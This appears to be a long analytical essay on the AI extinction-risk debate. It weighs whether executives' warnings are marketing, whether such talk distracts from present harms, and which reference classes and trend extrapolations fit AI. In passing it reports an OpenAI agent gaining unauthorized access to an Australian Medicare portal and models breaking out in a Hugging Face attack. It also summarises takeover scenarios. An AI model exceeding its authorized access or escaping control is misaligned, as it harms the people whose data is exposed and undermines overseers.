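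Still, his evidence shows that groups with a financial or political interest in preventing regulation worked hard to discredit people who want it. That is closer to the tobacco strategy than anything Baum found in 2018. His evidence doesn't show whether the skeptics are right, since a lobbyist can promote a true claim.

### Alexander's rebuttal and the best case against it

Alexander says that all the stories about a corporate plot are "clearly false", and gives three reasons.

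His first point is that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey in which over half of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad, along with Hinton, Bengio and several people who left AI companies to raise the alarm. He writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he quit in 2023, so Bengio is the better example.

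The second reason is that the executives were worried about AI risk before they had companies. Alexander links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion of AI risk strategy among Amodei, Yudkowsky and others. Amodei did not work in technology at the time. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he wanted AI organizations to cooperate instead of racing one another. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley says OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help them raise more money and win.

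The third is that a plot like this would be "incredibly dumb". Anthropic's experience gives that some support, because the warnings, if they are advertising, have annoyed many of the people whose help an AI company needs. The Pentagon tried to label the company a security risk, and the government temporarily banned one of its more advanced models. An AI investor quoted by Fortune complained that Amodei was feeding the public's dislike of AI, which has contributed to opposition to data centers.

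Ball's own history of the extinction story includes Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company, which weakens his subtitle's claim that the AI industry imposed the story on everyone else. Alexander had already argued against Chiang, in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), that philosophers and scientists took up the worry before Silicon Valley tycoons did. Ball's essay also contains a better objection, which doesn't depend on the executives lying. He thinks they believe their own myth, and that journalists assume the people who build a technology must know best whether it will kill us.

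Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, writes that "just because *they* believe *it* doesn't mean *we* should believe *them*". He says practically everyone in AI safety is also part of the Rationalist community, a mostly online movement devoted to clearer reasoning. People may sincerely hold a belief that spread through their social circle even if there is little evidence for it.

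A week later, Karpf (2026) examined Amodei's remedy in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine, but pointed out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, with talk of a $30 trillion market. Karpf wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", argued that his proposals all benefited Anthropic, and expected him to revise them if they hindered the company.

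The evaluators are Karpf's main example. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If the evaluators earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn, Karpf predicts, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn the same, the money will have to come from funders who are invested in the company. Banks also have supervisors working among their staff, as Amodei says, but Karpf replies that they are there only because the government requires it. (Benton moved in the opposite direction, from Anthropic to METR, though his move also illustrates how small this world is.)

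The best argument against Alexander is that people can be honestly afraid of AI and still prefer the solution that happens to benefit them. It is strong because it doesn't assume anyone is plotting. Alexander has strong evidence that Amodei did not invent the danger to sell a product. But he says much less about whether Amodei's company should help write the rules, where its financial interest matters most.

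### How much is a warning worth?

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that next year's AI models will be too dangerous to release. Then an executive warns you that they will be. How much should the warning change your estimate?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the answer in terms of odds:

*new odds = old odds × (probability of the warning if the claim is true ÷ probability of the warning if it is false)*

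The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. If the executive would give the warning with probability 0.9 whether or not it is true, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1. The odds therefore stay at 1 to 9, and the probability that the claim is true stays at 10%. Another speaker's warning can change that probability a good deal if its ratio is far from 1. The numbers here are made up.

| Speaker | Would warn if true | Would warn if false | Likelihood ratio | Your new belief |
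|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns whatever happens | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 10% |
| Is inclined to warn | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 25% |
| Hates giving warnings | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 53% |

The first speaker's warning gives no evidence either way about whether the models are safe. It would count against the claim only if the speaker were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was. People often infer from "he would say that anyway" that the claim must be false, but that doesn't follow. Likewise, if an investor has a 0.9 probability of calling AI safe whether or not it is, you can ignore the reassurance, but it isn't a sign of danger.

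The ratio also doesn't depend on sincerity. A true believer whom no evidence could move gives you no information about whether the claim is true, and neither does a salesman. So proving that Amodei means what he says is only part of what Alexander needs to show.

Amodei changed his mind about slowing down. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the risks from them, and that he became convinced only in the last few months. So his support for a slowdown depended on circumstances. But over those years AI became more dangerous, by his account, and Anthropic took the lead. His essay is decent evidence if the danger persuaded him, but hardly any if Anthropic's lead did. An outsider can't easily tell which it was, and he may not be certain himself.

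All this applies only when you are relying on the speaker's word. You can check an argument yourself, and it is just as good or bad whoever makes it. The Hugging Face attack happened at a rival company, and nobody has to trust Amodei to believe it happened. But his worry that a similar swarm might soon take over the internet rests mostly on his judgment about how fast capabilities will grow. Even when you can check an argument, the speaker's motive is a reason to look for what they left out, since people can mislead you using only facts.

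### Three rough tests

Nobody can measure these probabilities for a real person, but there are three rough ways to judge whether a speaker would have said the same thing anyway.

One test is whether a speaker made the claim before standing to gain from it. Amodei passes this test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, "long before Anthropic was founded", and the record of the 2013 discussion is older still. He also supported part of his remedy, cooperation among AI organizations, in 2017, when he had no company to protect. This weakens Karpf's suspicion about the second step of the plan more than his objection to the evaluators. Skepticism also passes the test, since Baum traces academic doubts about human-level AI back to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in 1965, long before anyone could make a fortune from the technology.

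A speaker who held an opinion before there was any money in it did not adopt it for money, but may have wanted to belong to a group or to feel important. A very old opinion may also be one that the speaker would never have given up.

One test of a speaker's motives is whether they gave anything up. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions too, but that estimate is uncertain because Tenbarge cites a report that Coxon had been at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most. Amodei's essay does less well on this test. He says that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and the one step that Anthropic took alone did not require it to slow down.

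Optimists can also lose something by stating their opinions. Trump called the danger a hoax less than two months before the midterm elections, when, according to Fortune, the public's view of AI was overwhelmingly negative. If his posts lost him votes, that would be some evidence that he meant them, but he could mean them and be wrong. A sacrifice is more informative when the speaker also knows the subject well. The optimists' equivalent of Kokotajlo would be an alignment researcher who gave up a well-paid job after concluding that the risk was tiny.

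People with nothing obvious to gain also disagree about extinction. Bengio and many of the academics in Alexander's survey are on the pessimist side, while Mitchell, Narayanan and Kapoor, who are also academics, are on the other. They would probably still disagree if every AI company closed.

Agreement also counts for less when people got their opinion from each other. Two speakers who each have a likelihood ratio of 3 should raise your belief from 10% to 50% if they made up their minds separately. If the second is only repeating the first, the first should raise your belief to 25% and the second should leave it there. Agreement among Greenwood's drone bloggers would also count for less, even if every one of them were honest, because whoever hired them chose people who already believed in the dogs. The same applies when an investor fills a panel with other AI investors.

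## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the AI industry argue that talk of extinction uses up attention needed for present harms, but they often combine three claims that need different evidence. The first is that companies intend to distract people, which is an accusation about motives. The second is that extinction talk does distract people, which is a claim about cause and effect and could be true even if everyone giving the warnings is sincere. The third is that attention should go elsewhere, which is a judgment about priorities and could be right even if extinction talk distracted nobody.

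Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, moves between all three. She declines to guess what the executives believe, but argues that talk of existential risk is a "highly convenient" way to avoid dealing with known harms. She finds it suspicious that the September 2026 warnings came just as opposition to data centers was growing and schools were banning AI from classrooms. But suspicious timing is evidence about motives, which she had set aside, and talk of extinction can be convenient for a company without distracting anyone. To show that the warnings distracted people, she would need evidence that the opposition weakened. The AI investor who complained to Fortune feared instead that Amodei was making the public dislike AI even more.

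### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the distraction argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews, and then rejected most of it. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Their version goes like this:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
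   - it increases hype and investment in AI;
   - it lets tech executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for self-regulation;
   - it leads AI companies to frame the debate around future risks;
   - it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

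For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than extinction talk, and it also explains why more people began to worry. Executives have a loud voice in AI policy, but tobacco and energy executives also had one in policy on their own industries, and they usually got their way by playing risks down. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk, partly because it overlooked the dangers of smaller models.

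They dispute premise 2, arguing that attention isn't always zero-sum, because worry about one danger from a technology can draw attention to its other dangers. They accept that there could be some distraction, but not much.

These objections work better against the argument as Swoboda and colleagues wrote it than against the critics, for whom any one of the four effects could be enough. Some of the evidence is also out of date. Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that companies frame the debate around future risks, but in September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all called for a slowdown within about a week of each other. The year after Newsom's veto, California adopted SB 53, the law on safety protocols that Anthropic had supported.

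### What happens when people read about extinction?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about immediate risks or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

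Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table gives the average change from reading the existential headlines. Asterisks mark results that were still statistically significant after adjustment for multiple tests.

| What people rated | February 2024 (3,000 in US) | May 2024 (1,500 in US, 1,500 in UK) | June 2024 (4,800 in US) |
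|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capacity to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

So the headlines made people a bit more worried about existential harm and, if anything, a bit more worried about immediate harm too. The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which had an adjusted p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. It would have been real evidence of distraction if the larger June experiment had found it too, but that experiment found a small rise, indistinguishable from zero. When the June experiment put the two kinds of risk side by side, people thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones and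 about equally serious if they happened.

The article's title overstates these results, which show no consistent sign of distraction. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones. A pessimist response, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further and says the distraction claim "simply is not true".

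Survey experiments haven't settled whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Participants could give every risk a ten, whereas an editor has one front page and a legislature has limited days in session. Participants also read five headlines once, which is very different from years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) rightly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leave open the effects on public agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

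### Newspapers, money and lawmakers

Alexander sums up the charge, as applied to newspapers, as the claim that every inch about human extinction leaves an inch less for plagiarism and water use. To see how much space extinction gets, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used GPT-4o to list the negative effects of AI mentioned in English-language news from 27 countries (*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, 2025). They found 47,731 mentions in 16,312 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the pause letter and the wave of extinction warnings in 2023.

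Existential risks ranked fifth of six categories in news coverage, behind societal risks, legal and rights-related risks, unsafe content and effects on people's thinking, in that order. Environmental risks ranked last. The sample omits most paywalled articles and ends two years before the warnings of September 2026, but extinction clearly did not dominate the news. Critics concerned about data centers may feel vindicated by the environment's low ranking, but the count doesn't show that extinction, rather than AI's benefits or unrelated news, displaced environmental coverage.

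Some coverage is hard to assign to either side. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of articles using the language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after ChatGPT came out, and that more articles mentioned "AI risks" without specifying them.

Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, makes a harsher accusation than distraction. He says a decade of "Doomer" talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more every time someone predicts the end of the world. But ChatGPT explains much of the investment, and Lennard mentions that AI stocks fell during the September warnings, which Marcus's theory would not predict.

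Groups that work on present harms don't seem to have lost funding or public interest in 2023, when extinction warnings first became big news. Swoboda and colleagues cite data from that year showing that funders kept supporting AI ethics organizations and that search interest in AI ethics held steady or grew. The data rule out an immediate collapse but not a slower decline since then, and the organizations might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

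The academic argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is strongest on policy. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that stories of catastrophe already shape political decisions. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction in a 2023 speech to the European Parliament. A year later Bengio became chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Center for AI Safety, which had organized a 2023 statement on extinction, helped draft the California bill that Newsom vetoed.

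These examples show that pessimists have influence, but not that lawmakers would otherwise have spent the time on bias or surveillance. In one baffling example, Bareis and colleagues credit Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance with helping to move existential risk to the center of US policymaking, though Andreessen thinks the risk is nonsense and pays to fight AI regulation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites pushback from Britain's House of Lords, which called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers.

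Bareis and colleagues have better evidence for a subtler distraction. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers about existential risk and found that few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. A lawmaker who relied on these papers could overlook who owns AI, even after spending plenty of time on the subject.

### Does fear of superintelligence weaken ordinary security?

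On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government twelve weeks later, in an email to Medicare's public inbox. The government says it has no evidence that the agent reached anyone's health records.

Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, argues that this is what danger from AI really looks like, and that the companies' obsession with a "machine god" makes it worse. Pessimists, he argues, imagine a superintelligence clever enough to get past any security control. If they are right, security can't save anyone, so only alignment is worth working on. He quotes an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who says the only recourse "in the long run" is to make AI systems not want to do bad things. Korman concludes that the doomers "are the risk".

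This argument is better than the one about newspapers, because alignment and security compete for money and engineers inside a company, and a manager who thought security was hopeless in the long run might well neglect it now. *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* makes the related argument that the labs' commitment to superintelligence leaves them unable to reform.

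But Korman goes too far when he says that pessimists aren't warning about failed security controls. Bengio told the UN Security Council about agents escaping containment, and pessimists have talked about the Hugging Face attack ever since it happened. The words "in the long run" also matter, because someone can think that security controls will eventually fail and still want good ones today. And a company in a hurry could tell a government about a breach twelve weeks late without believing in superintelligence or thinking about extinction. A good test would be whether AI companies that expect superintelligence have worse security than similar companies that don't.

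### Are human failings the real danger?

Even if talk of extinction takes no attention away from present harms, critics could still say that it deserves less attention. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made this argument by contrasting "fearmongering narratives" with "serious discussion about actual risks". But the two sides disagree about whether extinction is an actual risk, and the contrast assumes that it is not.

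A more careful argument for the same priority says that the danger lies in people and not in AI. In *VentureBeat*, Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, writes that he is more afraid of humans using AI to "oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness, ignorance or malice.
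2. People can therefore reduce the threat by dealing with those failings.
3. They have good reasons to deal with them anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

The conclusion doesn't follow, since people could work on both human failings and takeover scenarios. They might even have to study takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter most. The opening premise is also doubtful, because several research groups could each behave sensibly and still produce something dangerous when someone combines their results. A defender could call that a failing too, perhaps a lack of coordination. But if every technological accident counts as a human failing, the premise no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

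Swoboda and colleagues add that humanity may get only one chance with a superintelligence, and that people may not be able to overcome their failings well enough. One reason for doubt is that at least one of two leading experts, Hinton and LeCun, must be badly wrong about the risk.

The argument is also weaker against pessimists than it seems, because human failings are already part of their case. Benton blames companies for racing when they should be careful. A pessimist can agree with Franzen about human nature and conclude that such people should not be building a superintelligence. The two sides disagree mostly about whether regulators and companies can fix enough of these failings before AI becomes so powerful that mistakes can't be reversed.

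### The same complaint in reverse

Some pessimists think ordinary life with AI, including its ordinary problems, distracts from the larger danger of extinction. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a podcast episode from March, introduces Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, as someone who never moved on. Everyone else, according to the episode, went from discussing extinction to using AI for work, school and planning their kids' birthday parties.

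This complaint has the same weakness as the original, because it treats public attention as fixed. Six months later extinction was back in the headlines, and according to Lennard, the fights over data centers and classrooms were growing at the same time. One month is weak evidence, but it fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding better than it fits either complaint.

Pessimists may even need to talk about present harms to hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to keep people engaged, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't picture themselves in the scenario. Public concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. But people worried about their jobs may ask for job protection, which would do nothing to stop a superintelligence.

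The two kinds of danger partly overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI could make other existential risks worse. In a hypothetical case, a convincing fake video could push two nuclear powers closer to war, and both camps would want to prevent that. They would still disagree about other spending. Swoboda and colleagues point out that removing biased and toxic material from training data could be a priority for someone worried about present harms but look useless to someone worried about extinction.

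## Which past cases does AI resemble?

How much anyone should spend on preventing extinction depends partly on how likely it is. There are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate that probability, so both sides estimate it from a reference class of other past cases. But every event belongs to many classes, and these can give different probabilities. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this *reference class problem* in 1949, in a passage quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026).

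A 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons can be grouped with other 60-year-olds, smokers or marathon runners, and an insurer would get a different risk of death from each group. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) explains the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that basically every interpretation of probability faces some version of this problem. Optimists and pessimists therefore can't avoid it by redefining probability.

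Sometimes the reference class is easy to choose. To predict what a new railway will cost, planners can find similar past projects, work out how their costs were distributed, and place the new railway in that distribution. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) recommends this method, called *reference class forecasting*, to correct planners' optimism about their own projects. The method needs many similar past projects, so it is hard to apply to superintelligence, which nobody has built yet.

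### The same AI at 1% and 57%

Laplace's rule of succession turns a count of past cases into a probability. If *s* of *n* cases ended badly, the chance that the next one will is:

*(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)*

The rule assumes that before you saw any cases, you thought every rate of bad outcomes from 0% to 100% was equally likely. It has the same effect as adding one good and one bad imaginary case to the record, so even a record with no bad outcomes never gives a zero probability of one. The counts below are illustrative.

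| Class | Bad outcomes | Cases | Estimate for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technologies | 0 | 100 | 1 ÷ 102 ≈ 1% |
| New technologies that changed the whole economy | 0 | 10 | 1 ÷ 12 ≈ 8% |
| Less capable groups meeting more capable ones | 3 | 5 | 4 ÷ 7 ≈ 57% |
| Superintelligences | 0 | 0 | 1 ÷ 2 = 50% |

The facts about AI are the same in every row, so the estimates differ only because of the class chosen. Two people who both compare AI with other technologies can reach estimates that differ by a factor of eight, depending on whether they include the food mixer. Only the class in the last row fits AI exactly, and its 50% comes entirely from the two imaginary cases.

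Averaging the classes still requires choosing how much weight to give each one. Someone who gives the 100 technologies 90% of the weight and the five encounters 10% gets 6.6%, most of which comes from the five encounters. A clean record is also weaker evidence about extinction than about other disasters, because if an earlier technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. Choices like these help explain why opponents in the Forecasting Research Institute's study had such different starting points.

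### Which features carry over to AI?

Optimists often compare fears about AI to past panics and failed prophecies. In 1910 some people feared that gas from the tail of Halley's Comet would poison everyone, and preachers have been predicting the end of the world for much longer. These cases show that frightening stories spread easily and that people can be very sure of an apocalypse that never comes, and both lessons apply to AI. But the comet was harmless for reasons unrelated to people's fears, and those reasons don't apply to AI. This set of cases is also biased, because people stop calling a fear a panic once it comes true.

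On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described a dispute about COVID between "growthers", who extrapolated the early spread of the virus, and "base-raters", who thought very bad scenarios were unlikely because the world seldom changes quickly. The growthers were right. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded and which published "AI 2027", uses this example against AI optimists in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper acknowledges that a critic could cite Halley's Comet in reply.

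Electricity and the internet are better comparisons, since they changed nearly every industry and AI may do the same. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) lists what is normal for such a technology: bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs, a chaotic period before safety rules catch up, and contests between attack and defense that stabilize without destroying the world. But cars, Thompson writes, "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses," and the comparison fails if AI starts building better AI.

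Pessimists prefer the comparison with a more capable species meeting a less capable one. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people decide, even though hardly anyone wishes them harm. A superintelligence might likewise decide humanity's future without hating anyone. However, gorillas did not build humans and could not test, retrain or switch them off. The extinctions people have caused also amount to one case rather than hundreds, because they all result from the same species taking over.

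Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison. Like Pinker, they deny that intelligence is a single scale, and they add that power is what matters and that people get most of it from their tools. In their view, modern humans are in a sense already "superintelligent" compared with ancestors who had much the same brains. Kokotajlo's group answers that size has no single definition either, yet a jumbo jet is still larger than a human. This answers the objection about scales but not the one about tools, since a person with AI may be able to keep up with an AI for much longer than a gorilla could keep up with us.

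Nuclear weapons resemble AI in that rival countries race to build something that could kill on an enormous scale. But they can't copy themselves or choose their own targets, and they need rare materials that inspectors can track. Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear *power* is the right comparison for accidents. They argue that there was no race to deploy it carelessly because accidents do local harm and turn the public against the technology. But their analysis leaves out military AI, where the comparison with weapons is strongest. An optimist could even find the weapons reassuring, since nobody has used one in war since 1945. Even with that record, forecasters disagree about the risk. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%.

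The remaining class is AI's own past. Karnofsky (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, recalls that until roughly a decade ago it was easy to name things that most people did with little effort and AI did badly, such as identifying an object in a picture. A great advantage of this class is that it requires no analogy. But no past AI system could have taken over the world, so the class provides some evidence about what AI will be able to do and very little about whether that will be fatal.

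### Kokotajlo's complaint about the "outside view"

Most of these reference classes are analogies. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2021), Kokotajlo wrote that a reference class needs a large sample of closely similar cases, while an analogy needs only a few loosely similar ones.

His target was the phrase "outside view". It originally meant ignoring the details of a case and looking at the statistics of similar ones, a method with good evidence behind it. But he had noticed people, himself included, using it for a whole list of other things:

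- extending a trend
- averaging the results of several methods
- deferring to experts or to the crowd
- adjusting an estimate because they suspected themselves of bias
- starting from a gut feeling that an event is rare
- distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction

He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class. He listed things people called the outside view and things they called the *inside* view, and both lists included researcher Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of when transformative AI will arrive.

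Kokotajlo objected to people claiming the good reputation of reference class forecasting for something closer to a hunch, and asked them to name the method they were using. He was not against any of the methods themselves. His advice also applies to his own side, because neither "look what happened to the gorillas" nor "this sounds like a doomsday cult" is a base rate.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

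Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there is "no useful reference class" for AI risk and refuse to put a probability on it. *Big bang, low bar* offers the good reply that engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded either. When doing nothing is itself a choice, people have to work with rough expert judgments.

The two do use a reference class for a different question, how fast AI will change the world. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they group it with electricity, computers and the internet, and divide its progress into four stages:

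1. *Invention*: researchers find new methods, such as large language models.
2. *Innovation*: companies turn the methods into products.
3. *Adoption*: a person or a firm decides to use a product.
4. *Diffusion*: use spreads through society, and firms, habits and laws change to suit it.

Different things limit the speed of each stage, so a sudden advance in the first doesn't necessarily speed up the last. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they rebuilt their factories around production lines. The IMF (2025) makes the same comparison and expects AI's full benefits to require new ways of working. In August 2024, 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5% of work hours.

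Safety concerns slow the development and use of AI further. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but then missed two thirds of cases. During development, it had learned to look at whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a signal that comes too late to warn the doctor. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them crash millions of times to learn. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Narayanan, Cotra said that developers have to wait for real-world data and that people may not want to be the guinea pigs.

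Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing quickly. When some readers came round to their view after a disappointing OpenAI release, they wrote in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that those readers might not have understood it.

Kokotajlo's group replied that the pace of change will depend on the fastest adopters, and that Narayanan and Kapoor were looking at the slowest. Hospitals may take years to buy sepsis software, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In "AI 2027", the adopters who matter most are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. An AI company can use its own models for AI research without waiting for slower adopters such as hospitals.

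Narayanan and Kapoor thought the first point relied on misleading statistics. Surveys of doctors count things like transcribing dictated notes as AI use, and the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen only from 11% to 12% in a year. On the second, they said that AI that improves itself would still run into limits outside the system, such as regulation and the need for real-world tests. But they conceded in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens. The two teams later wrote an article together, but at this stage they disagreed even about how fast people were adopting AI.

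Slow diffusion is a strong argument about jobs and productivity, where the history of electricity is directly relevant. It is weaker on extinction, because an AI takeover could happen before most offices had reorganized to use AI. To extend the argument to extinction, Narayanan and Kapoor need their further claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not while companies develop it. The Hugging Face attack is evidence against that claim, since OpenAI was still testing the models that broke in. They could fairly reply that the remedy is ordinary security, which they already recommend.

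### Why a curve must flatten, and why that doesn't help much

Trend extrapolation assumes that a quantity will keep growing as it has grown before. In a simple example from its update for the second quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project forecasts when somebody will build an "automated coder", an AI so good that its company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using it.

The forecast uses *uplift*, the number of times faster that programmers work with AI. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that uplift is now 2, that the part of it above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

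*log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months*

People disagree about the current uplift. METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2, though it thought its figures were too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, who may well be biased in the other direction, gave an average estimate of 4. With the same doubling time and the same target, uplift would reach the target in 13 months if it starts at 4, and in 44 months if it starts at 1.04. So two people who agree about the trend can still differ by two and a half years because they disagree about current uplift.

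Kokotajlo's group also extrapolated revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete, and got similar dates from all three methods. Kokotajlo took this agreement as a reason for a little more confidence. It is only a small reason, because the same people chose the level that each trend had to reach, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views.

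Optimists often point out, correctly, that exponential growth can't last, because chips, electricity and money eventually run out. COVID's curve flattened too, but only after the virus had spread around the world. Growth toward a ceiling looks almost exactly like endless growth until it gets close, so AI's curve so far can't show where the ceiling is. A ceiling ten times higher would allow just over three more doublings, which would take about 17 months at Kokotajlo's rate.

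An optimist therefore needs a reason to expect the curve to flatten before AI becomes dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor offer one for forecasting and persuasion, two skills that matter a great deal in takeover stories. They think world events depend so much on chance that trained people already predict them about as well as possible, and that AI won't do meaningfully better than teams of such people using simple tools. They expect the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

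Kokotajlo's group saw no reason why the limit on forecasting skill should be at the current human level. In 1980, they wrote, people would have put it at the level of professional pundits, whom superforecasters later beat. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that people improved by using better tools and methods, and can keep improving with AI. The limit probably also varies by subject. Sports leagues, for example, use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, which makes results hard for anyone to predict (Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*).

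### How the forecasts are doing

The forecasting prediction has held so far, but narrowly. In mid-2026, Alexander reviewed the evidence in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In the spring Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions, people took the first two places and an AI system came third. He judged the best people and the best AI systems too close to tell apart, and the trend he drew has AI catching up with the top professionals around the start of 2027.

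In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed similar claims that were based on a different test. It objected that the test compared AI with answers superforecasters had given in July 2024, mostly while working alone. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but its objection matters because Narayanan and Kapoor specifically named *teams*. Their broader view, that AI will far outperform people at relatively few real-world tasks, looks weaker now that an AI has solved Navier-Stokes.

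"AI 2027" makes many more dated predictions. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which in late 2025 trains a model that is especially good at helping with AI research. The model automates much of the company's coding in early 2026, and by the middle of the year China is pooling its AI projects to catch up. During 2027, AI takes over all of the coding, then the research, and becomes superintelligent. In one of the two endings the AI kills everybody, and in the other people slow its development in time to keep control of it.

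Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible given how detailed it was. Every detail makes a story less likely to come true, so it shouldn't be read as the single most likely future. The scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

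The outcomes below come from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and the later update.

| Prediction in "AI 2027" | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year (2025) | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI got there by October |
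| Leader 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals (late 2025) | Top US companies 0 to 2 months apart |
| China about six months behind (mid-2026) | About seven months |
| China pools its AI projects (mid-2026) | No sign of it |

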